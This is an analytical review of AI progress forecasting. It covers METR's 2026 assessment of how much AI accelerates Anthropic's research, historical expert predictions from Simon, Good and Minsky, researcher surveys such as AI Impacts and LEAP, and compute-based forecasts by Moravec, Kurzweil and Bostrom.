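The most direct way to measure how AI affects productivity is to randomly choose which tasks people may use it on. METR did this in early 2025 with experienced open-source developers. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20% on average.

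That trial is now a poor guide to how useful AI is, because the models were much weaker than today's. Kwa also attributes part of the misjudgement to developers' inexperience with AI, which would not apply to Anthropic's staff. The trial's lesson about self-reports is less dated. Kwa reports that METR could no longer run a randomised trial to measure the gain, because developers had come to prefer working with AI so strongly. Anyone who did agree to work without AI would probably benefit less from it than most, which would bias the result downwards.

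Researchers have mostly had to rely on self-reports to estimate how much AI helps. In a broad METR survey, engineers and researchers reported a gain of around 2 times. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median estimate was that they could produce about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. The question covered only projects they would have worked on anyway, which should exclude extra work of little value. Even so, Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower.

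In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's use of an earlier staff survey. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the way Anthropic had framed the survey, and METR's own research showing how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* rejects the fourfold figure. Its rough guess, made with low confidence, is that AI had the same effect as making staff work 1.55 times as fast. It says well-informed Anthropic employees would probably give a figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. By the rule of thumb that Kwa uses, a fourfold labour gain would more than double the overall pace of progress, while a 1.55-fold gain would raise it by about 27%.

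### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, starts with how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, rather than with the work that AI does, and then examines why. Over 11 weeks, METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

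The central measurement is how fast the scores of Anthropic's models have risen on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

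METR's overall conclusion was that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. Two choices in the analysis matter a good deal:

- **Which models to count.** Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a different story, with one jump at Mythos and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models make that much harder to believe.
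- **Which companies to count.** When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

Across all the alternative analyses, the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. At the low end there is hardly any acceleration to explain.

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but described this estimate as substantially uncertain (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

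Together, these numbers imply a smaller effect of AI than the headline does. If progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80% of the increase, the pace without the extra AI help would be about 1.2 times the old one, so AI multiplies it by about 1.7. Kwa's simplest model, which uses entirely different data, gives a similar figure of 1.8 for the second quarter. The match offers only limited support for either figure, because both have wide margins and their baselines differ. Kwa compares today's staff with staff who have no AI, whereas METR's earlier period already included some AI help.

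Outsiders cannot check most of the case. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it listed what it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz reads METR as implying that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but readers have to take it on trust. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

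The finding changed some minds. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz was surprised that so many people, including METR's own team, had not expected more.

### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" at a doubling of the pace of progress. In April 2026 the company said it was well short of a sustained doubling due to AI. In its public risk report that August, it said AI had sped up progress significantly but had not doubled the pace.

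The unredacted report that METR read was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. "About 2" would have given readers a rather different impression from "not yet 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

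Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November assessment as showing that Anthropic had passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. On 10 November, in an amended securities filing for its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold. It said it based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. This distinction is fair, because METR's central estimates of AI's own contribution are somewhat below a doubling. Anthropic's reasoning also makes the announcement partly a forecast, so it adds little to the evidence about how much AI contributes today.

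### Where current practice falls on the 2002 scale

AI development at a company like Anthropic spans two stages of Yudkowsky's scale of human-driven and AI-driven improvement. In some parts of the work, progress still depends on the programmers' creativity (stage 3), while in others the AI makes the same kinds of improvements as the programmers do (stage 4).

Coding has reached stage 4 and perhaps gone beyond it. Claude writes most of the code, and many of Anthropic's staff consider it about as good as their own. Running well-specified experiments is at least as far along, since Claude beats skilled people on some of these tasks. Choosing research directions remains at stage 3. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (30 November 2026), AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results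 to pursue. Research as a whole therefore fits best late in stage 3.

METR's numbers don't justify placing AI at the stage after 4, where it contributes about as much as the programmers. If progress would fall from 2 to 1.2 times the old rate without the extra AI help, that is a drop of about 40%, but it doesn't mean the people contribute only the other 60%. Without the people, progress would probably fall by much more than 60%, because the agents would have nobody to choose the problems or decide which results to trust.

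It is uncertain whether the remaining human part will shrink at the same speed. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. This assumes that the last parts of the job are no harder to automate than the first. AISI describes the speed and extent of automation as uncertain and gives reasons why progress could slow down or speed up. Anthropic lists several things that could slow it down: good research judgement might not come from more computing power and data, chips and electricity could run short, and people may not be able to review the work as fast as AI produces it. The company considers a stall unlikely. It argues that great new ideas are rare and that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and trying again, which Claude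 already does well.

Better evidence about models' judgement would most strengthen the case for rating research as a whole at stage 4. Anthropic could repeat its next-step test on randomly chosen moments, using human judges who don't know which suggestions came from the model. The case would also be stronger if discoveries from AI-led projects held up more often at production scale, and if models designed evaluations that METR's staff wanted to use. A 30% or 40% share of AI-led work would be weaker evidence unless outsiders could see which work it included.

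Measuring the stage beyond that requires a more direct comparison. A company could give two groups the same computing budget for several months, with people choosing the research directions in one and AI choosing them in the other, and compare how much each group improved the next model. Both groups would use AI to write the code, so the comparison would isolate the choice of directions, which people still control.

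AI progress will become a runaway process only if faster research keeps producing still faster research, and none of this would show that it will. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. A roughly twofold speed-up, driven mostly by labour, is evidence against the view that a fixed supply of computing power would cancel out nearly all the benefit of extra researchers, but a shortage of computing power could still begin to matter later.

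## Forecasts based on expert judgement

The first people to forecast general machine intelligence were mostly those writing the first AI programs, and they judged by how quickly their work seemed to be going. Their best-known forecasts, made between 1957 and 1970, gave dates that were far too early. Since 2016, AI researchers in large surveys have often given dates that were too late, at least for tasks that AI has since mastered.

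### Simon and Newell's ten-year predictions

In a 1957 talk, published the next year with Allen Newell, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value.

Deep Blue beat Kasparov at chess in 1997, thirty years after the deadline. A reasonable date for the theorem prediction is 1996, when a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open for more than sixty years. Someone who doubts that this theorem was important enough might choose May 2026, when the unit distance conjecture was disproved. The music prediction has no clear date because critics rarely agree. In 1997, an audience at the University of Oregon mistook a piece by David Cope's composing program for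 genuine Bach, which probably comes close enough to meeting the prediction.

In 1950, Alan Turing expected that by about 2000 a machine would fool 30% of judges after five minutes of typed conversation. GPT-4.5 easily beat that figure in a five-minute test published in 2025, so his forecast was about 25 years too early.

Simon also said in the 1957 talk that machines would "in a visible future" handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave no date, so nobody can score the prediction. Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project. He thinks this one sounds like a forecast for the next few decades, given the predictions around it.

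### "Any work that a man can do"

In his most quoted forecast, from 1960, Simon wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing "any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser points out that the rest of the passage is about comparative advantage, the economic principle that work goes to whoever is relatively best at it. If a machine can calculate a thousand times as cheaply as a person but garden only slightly more cheaply, it makes sense to leave the gardening to the person. Simon expected people in 1980 to still be doing rough manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unstructured problems and dealing with other people face to face.

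Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon was predicting anything like HLMI. He is partly right, because Simon did not expect people to be out of work and didn't claim that machines would do everything more cheaply, as the later HLMI surveys require. But comparative advantage determines which jobs people keep, and it doesn't qualify Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do. That claim was false in 1980 and is still false, as shown by the language models that struggle to control a simulated humanoid robot. His list of the work people would keep longest has proved much more accurate than his date.

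### Good's dates

I. J. Good gave ranges as well as dates, which was unusual:

| Year of forecast | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain" | About 1979, with a range of roughly 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | A machine that designs better machines, and an explosion in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probably than not within the twentieth century |
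| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take ten years |

The 1959 range comes from Good's phrase "20 years multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". It applied only if someone built the machine within a hundred years, which he thought merely "odds on". His estimate therefore left a substantial chance of no such machine before 2059, which people can easily omit when they quote the twenty years.

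In 1962 Good also wrote that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He thought a much more expensive version would have the potential of a human baby, and that a little more money would produce a baby Newton. People would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good guessed that this would cost about $500 million, but gave a range of $50 million to $5 billion.

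Between 1959 and 1970, he moved his central date 15 years later, and even his widest range ended in 2004. The order he predicted for the steps has also proved inaccurate. AI systems can now help with attempts to prove the Riemann hypothesis but have trouble controlling a body, which lizards do very well.

### Minsky and the magazine

Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the AI laboratory at MIT, said in 1961, at age 33, that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He died in 2016. In 1967 he was more definite, writing that "within a generation" machines would master all but a few areas of intellect and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved".

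If a generation is 25 to 30 years, Minsky's prediction should have come true between 1992 and 1997, when no program could hold an ordinary conversation. It describes 2026 fairly well, so he was about thirty years early. AI systems now write, program, translate and prove theorems, though they still have trouble with long-term memory and vision.

In a 1970 *Life* magazine article, Brad Darrach attributed a much more extreme forecast to Minsky. Minsky supposedly told him that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. The machine would then educate itself to genius level within months. Other researchers supposedly found this timetable a little wishful and asked for fifteen years.

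Minsky denied the quotation, wrote a long rebuttal, and in a later interview called it "made up". Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article, which do not depend on Minsky's denial. Darrach misspelled the name of Shakey, the robot the article was about, and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed the robot could travel about the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bert Raphael, who worked on Shakey, said Darrach described demonstrations he had never seen. The quotation is too doubtful to count against Minsky, and the 1967 forecast, which he certainly wrote, is better evidence of what he thought.

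Minsky later said that at the time he had really shared John McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take "from four to four hundred years". That range is too wide to be refuted or to help much with planning. Muehlhauser could not find Minsky endorsing this view before 1981, or McCarthy saying anything similar before 1977. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy had founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the aim of building a fully intelligent machine in a decade.

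### What the optimists reasoned from

The early researchers thought that chess and mathematical proof were representative of intelligence in general. Very clever people did both, and programs had begun to do them too. Most of the researchers believed that a few general principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. If so, they could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere and then apply them to everything else. Many also expected psychologists to find out how people think within years.

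The forecasts were weakest in generalizing from chess to everything else. Even then, it was easy to object that many brilliant chess players are unremarkable at other things. The forecasters also had little idea how difficulty would grow outside their simplified problems. A program that searches every combination of steps may do well with ten possible steps and fail with a thousand. So when a simple program worked, people took it to mean that they were on the way to a truly intelligent machine, a mistake that a 1982 article in *Fortune* called the "first-step fallacy".

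The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had attacked the same step in a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. Dreyfus argued that early programs for games, translation and problem solving succeeded on the parts that suited explicit rules, and that progress then slowed because the remaining parts did not. A good chess player notices a promising area of the board without counting through the alternatives, and a reader uses the situation to understand an ambiguous word without consulting a list of meanings. He thought people did not do these things by following rules quickly and unconsciously, so adding rules or speed would not reproduce them. He compared claims of progress in AI to a man climbing a tree and claiming progress towards the moon.

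Muehlhauser expected this report to be poor but came to think it was largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. He adds that AI researchers hardly replied to it, and often misrepresented it when they did.

Dreyfus underrated brute force in chess. A program beat him in 1967, and Deep Blue later beat Kasparov mainly by search. But that success did not carry over to other subjects, which supports his larger point. He also often wrote that "digital computers" could not do something when he meant computers programmed with explicit rules. The literal claim was wrong, since language models run on digital computers and handle ambiguous words very well. His criticism of explicit rules still holds up, because developers got that ability by training networks on examples and largely gave up writing the rules by hand.

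Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came closer still to the approach that worked. At a panel discussion in 1961, he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, one that dealt naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities" and in which no single component had an easily described function. This fairly describes a neural network, although today's networks run on ordinary digital chips. Shannon gave no date for such a machine. In 1963 he did not expect much from brain-like networks within a decade or two, and he thought machines smarter than people were a long way off.

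### How typical the famous forecasts were

Simon, Good and Minsky are easy to quote because they published their predictions. Muehlhauser notes that the vast majority of early AI papers contain nothing about how soon general intelligence would arrive, so there may have been many sceptics who did not publish their doubts.

The only early survey he found supports this. In 1972 Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence, asking when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level:

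| Answer | Period, counted from 1972 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Within 20 years | By 1992 | 27% |
| 20 to 50 years | 1992 to 2022 | 32% |
| More than 50 years | After 2022 | 42% |

The largest group was right, and only about a quarter were as optimistic as the famous forecasts. Michie apparently did not ask how confident people were, and some early enthusiasm had worn off by 1972, so a survey in 1960 might have found more optimism. Still, it would be unfair to treat Simon and Minsky as representative of the whole field.

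Muehlhauser also thinks accounts of later hype are exaggerated. In the early 1980s, companies spent heavily on expert systems, programs that applied specialists' rules to narrow jobs. One of them, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it about $40 million a year by 1986. The excitement was mostly about products like this rather than human-level AI. Researchers themselves introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn what would happen if expectations rose too far. The largest collection of forecasts contains only three made between 1971 and 1992 that give a date for human-level AI, and all three are extrapolations from computing power.

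### The database of predictions

Researchers at the Singularity Institute searched the literature and found 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) reduced each of the 95 to a single year. They used the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range, and the year by which human-level AI was 50% likely if the forecaster gave a probability.

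The predicted dates varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between forecasts were common. Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about forecasters. The data did not support the first, that people predict AI just in time to save them from death, because only 12 of 55 forecasts fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. They found some support for the second, that AI is always about twenty years away. Of 62 forecasts they classed as expert, 21 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert.

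Armstrong and Sotala's best-remembered finding, that experts were indistinguishable from non-experts, rests on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research project AI Impacts, noticed that the public dataset had no column recording who was an expert. The column they had used recorded how each forecaster had reached a date, with "expert authority" as one of the methods. An AI researcher who had reached a date by building a model could therefore be counted as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. Their comparison therefore doesn't show whether experts know more than non-experts about AI timelines.

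The clustering at around twenty years doesn't depend on those labels, since 34 of all 95 forecasts fall in that range. But the sample is narrow. Of the 65 forecasts by individuals that Muehlhauser sorted from the collection, 46 came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people whom one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. Most of the forecasts were easy for the Singularity Institute's contractors to find. Several of the futurists also knew each other from the same mailing lists, so the 65 forecasts are not all independent.

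Armstrong and Sotala have a better argument for distrusting experts' predicted dates, which doesn't depend on the database. Psychologists have found that experts judge better when the problem is repetitive, when it can be broken into parts, and above all when they quickly learn whether each judgement was right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicts human-level AI in thirty years gets no feedback in time to improve.

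They also separated "grind", which is work that yields to effort and money, from insight. People estimate grind fairly well. As an example of insight, they asked how anyone could estimate when mathematicians would solve the Riemann hypothesis. AI helped to prove it 14 years later.

### Surveys that were too late

AI Impacts has run the largest series of surveys of AI researchers, who qualify by publishing at leading conferences. This table sets its results for HLMI beside those of other surveys:

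| Survey | Respondents | Target | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | Four groups of experts | Most human professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| 2016 | 352 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| 2019 | AI researchers | Every or almost every task | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Every task, better and more cheaply | 2047 |

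The 2019 figure comes from Horowitz (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, and the 2016 and 2022 figures come from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). The forecast date hardly changed for six years, then moved about 12 years earlier within a single year. The obvious explanation is the release of ChatGPT between the last two surveys. AI Impacts also widened its sample from two conferences to six, so some of the change could reflect who answered.

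These dates are less precise than they look. For the HLMI question, AI Impacts asks some people when the chance of HLMI will reach a given level, such as 50%, and asks others what the chance will be by a given year. The two versions should give the same answer, but Sarma and colleagues report that framing can shift it by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same. AI Impacts then fits a probability curve to each person's answers and averages the curves. The published date is the year in which the average curve crosses 50%, so it may be a date that few respondents believe.

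Changing the outcome being forecast makes a bigger difference. The 2023 respondents put the full automation of all occupations at 2116, down from 2164 a year earlier but still decades after HLMI. AI Impacts' reanalysis *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions and always showing the range of individual responses. Both changes seem sensible, although combining the questions averages the conflicting answers without explaining why they conflict.

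Nobody can yet prove that the HLMI dates are too late, because HLMI does not exist, but forecasts for particular tasks are easier to check. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to write high-school essays as well as people by 2026, and ChatGPT could write decent ones in 2022. In 2023 they gave at least even odds that AI would build a payment-processing website from scratch or fine-tune a language model by 2028. Coding agents can now do that sort of work.

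The worst miss was in mathematics. The newest survey in the series, from December 2024, had 1,580 respondents, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, was about 2054. The Riemann hypothesis, which is one of those problems, was proved less than two years after the survey. The 2054 date was also odd because the 2023 survey had given 2047 for machines that could do every task, which includes proving theorems.

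Other forecasters did not do much better. The median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. This happened before 2040, so the forecast was not strictly wrong, but few people who expected it within a year would have put the chance as low as 60%. Todd, who is unusually bullish, had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, predicted that AI would soon solve such problems, but Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

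### The newest expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in June 2025, surveys AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records of predicting events, mostly political ones. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the early surveys and wrote long explanations of their answers.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports LEAP's most recent results on AGI, from April and May 2026. For this forecast, AGI means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system may cost at most five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

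The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047. These dates exclude the 20% chance that it doesn't happen before 2100. With that included, the experts' overall chance reaches 50% at around 2057. A panel may also take time to agree that AGI has arrived, as the argument over GPT-6 Astra suggests. The 2050 figure is therefore a poor guide to when the experts expect the technology itself.

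The same survey asked experts to predict the longest software task that AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours, and experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours, which covered most of the predicted rise with more than seven months of the year left.

Todd compared a wider set of forecasts with the results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but still underestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion at the end of 2026, but the two companies had passed $100 billion by July. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath problems by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 94% in September 2026.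 The heads of AI companies were the main group to be too optimistic, though only slightly. Developments they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen.

Todd gives two explanations for his errors, which probably apply to other forecasters too. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he forecast a pace between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as though they rose in a straight line. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, though it looks trivial, and the same proportional increase takes a score from 10% to 20%.

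The underestimates were mostly of benchmark scores and revenue. Forecasters who expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now were right. Respondents to a survey about 2025, largely junior AI professionals with short timelines, were also about right on most of the AI research benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. In AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, this group's median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task is 2030. Their success with one-year benchmark forecasts is weak evidence in their favour, because extending a trend by a year is much easier than knowing which abilities are still missing.

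METR's November assessment of Anthropic led some people to revise their forecasts again. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had given even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist before 2029. By definition, a company with such a system would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, now all expect it in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects similar revisions, including one by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz also notes that there are many sceptics. The LEAP survey predates METR's assessment and these revisions. Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from the different targets, since an AI could be the best researcher at Anthropic and still fall short of good professionals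 in some other occupation, but much of it looks like plain disagreement.

### Using past errors to judge present forecasts

Experts have predicted AI progress both too early and too late. Their predictions in the 1960s were too early, and some people argue from this that AGI is probably further away than experts now think. But the dates researchers gave in 2016 for AI writing essays and doing mathematics were too late, so moving them later on the basis of the 1960s record would have made them less accurate.

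Until AGI exists, a forecast of its arrival can fail only by being too early, so the record of failed forecasts would be lopsided even if experts had no bias. Suppose that in 2000 ten people each predicted a different date for AGI, at ten-year intervals from 2010 to 2100, and that it will arrive in 2040. By 2026 only the predictions of 2010 and 2020 have failed, both by being too early, although six of the ten will turn out to be too late. The 15 failed predictions in Armstrong and Sotala's database had to be too early for the same reason, so they can't show that forecasters tend to predict AGI too soon.

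A forecast of "about twenty years" made in 1965 was wrong, but the same forecast made in 2012 may turn out to be right. In 2012, forecasters who put AGI 16 to 25 years away expected it between 2028 and 2037, which many people now find reasonable or even late.

Experts also have better evidence than they used to. Simon and Minsky extrapolated from programs that did a few narrow tasks in simplified settings. Today's forecasters can test systems that already do a large share of desk work, and their forecasts about next year's benchmarks get the quick feedback that Armstrong and Sotala found missing. Forecasts about AGI itself still get no such feedback. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and success at predicting benchmarks does not fully make up for it.

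Part of the sceptical argument still holds, though it applies more to the reasoning behind forecasts than to their dates. Early researchers took progress in chess as a sign that computers would soon do everything else. Someone who now infers from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, or from METR's findings about well-specified tasks, that AI will be able to do every job may be making the same mistake. The inference is stronger today because one system does so many different things, but the skills that have improved fastest are again ones where a computer can check the answer. An expert who expects AGI in 2028 should be able to explain how AI will get good at other skills, such as running a shop for a year without losing money.

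Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake and overestimate how hard a task is for machines. The researchers who predicted a great mathematical proof by machine in 2054 presumably thought it needed some human quality that machines were far from having. Past errors in both directions justify giving wide ranges, but moving the middle of a range earlier or later requires evidence about the systems themselves.

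## Forecasts based on the growth of computing power

Some forecasters have tried to predict when general machine intelligence would arrive by using calculations instead of their impressions of research progress. They estimated how many calculations the human brain does each second, then extended the historical fall in the price of computing to find the year when an affordable computer would match the brain. They assumed that suitable software would exist by then or soon after. The roboticist Hans Moravec developed this method from the 1970s onwards, and Ray Kurzweil made it famous.

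### Moravec's calculation

Moravec began with the retina, because engineers had written programs that did roughly the same job. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives the calculation in full:

- The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points in the image, roughly ten times a second.
- A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100 = 1 billion instructions a second.
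- The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

The last step, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain, is the least certain. Moravec scaled by volume, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The same paper gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, and scaling by those numbers would have made the estimate a hundred times smaller. Even an error that large would move the date by only about 7 to 13 years if computing power doubles every one to two years, since a factor of 100 is between six and seven doublings.

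Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, which examined 200 million chess positions a second. An ordinary computer would have needed about 16,000 instructions for each position, or about 3 trillion instructions a second, which is a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, since nobody had measured that fraction. Chess programs on ordinary phones now beat every human player with much less computing than Deep Blue used.

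Moravec argued that machines with humanlike abilities would make economic sense only when they cost less than people, say when their "brains" cost about $1,000. Good personal computers of the late 1990s performed about 500 million instructions a second, so they had to become 200,000 times as fast, which takes between 17 and 18 doublings. Counting from 1998, they would reach that speed in about 2016 if computing power doubled every year, 2024 if it doubled every 18 months, and 2033 if it doubled every two years. Moravec thought the doubling time was shrinking and predicted that home computers would be fast enough before 2030.

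He had made several such estimates before, which Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution*:

| Forecast made | Calculations a second | Machine | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 1 trillion | A supercomputer, given an effort like the weapons laboratories' | Late 1990s |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
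| 1998 | 100 trillion | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

The two early dates depended on governments paying for a crash programme, and they did not. Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec multiplied his estimate of the computing power required by ten and cut the price to a tenth, but his predicted date hardly changed because the cost of computing had fallen faster than he expected.

Moravec's adviser, John McCarthy, thought existing computers were good enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs, joking that it would take "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec replied that computers in general became about 100,000 times as powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the machines that AI researchers could afford stayed at about one million instructions a second, which he compared to an insect. When researchers finally got faster machines, their programs improved too. In computer vision, a program could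 follow a white line with a million instructions a second and a road with a hundred million. If Moravec was right, the failures of the 1960s and 1970s were weak evidence of what larger computers would do.

Moravec expected human-level AI to come about 20 years after the necessary hardware, which leaves time to develop the software. In *Rise of the Robots*, he wrote that robot brains running 100 trillion instructions a second would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

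### Kurzweil's dates

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by counting connections between neurons instead of scaling up from the retina, as Moravec had. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure. In 2001 he predicted that $1,000 would buy this much computing power in 2023 and ten billion times as much, enough to match all of humanity, in 2049.

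He could set a much higher requirement than Moravec and still give an early date because he expected the growth rate itself to keep rising. He thought each new technology speeds up the development of the next, so computing power should grow faster than exponentially. Chip engineers at the time mostly expected growth to slow, because they could see that smaller transistors would soon stop bringing the usual gains in speed.

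Ray Kurzweil's best-known forecasts are that a machine will pass the Turing test and reach human level in 2029, and that the singularity will come in 2045. He calculated that by then the machine intelligence created in a single year would be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. He expected the software to come largely from scanning the brain in ever finer detail and copying how it works.

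The 16 years between the two dates are hard to explain. At a talk in about 2004, Yudkowsky asked why Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would continue at the same pace once machines were doing the research thousands of times faster than people. Kurzweil replied that the faster research was what would maintain the pace. That could be true if ideas were getting harder to find at just the rate needed to offset the faster research, but Kurzweil would need a reason to expect such a coincidence.

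### Vinge's window and Bostrom's range

In a 1993 essay, Vernor Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He listed four ways it could happen: an intelligent computer, a computer network that "wakes up", a very close link between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. The first three depended heavily on better hardware.

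Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, worked from two estimates of the brain. He took Moravec's 10¹⁴ as the lower one. For the upper one, he assumed that a computer would have to simulate every signal between neurons:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals a second × 5 bits = 2.5 × 10¹⁷

He rounded this to 10¹⁷. The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 did 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second, so it was about six doublings short of the lower estimate and sixteen short of the upper one. With a doubling every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower estimate between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.

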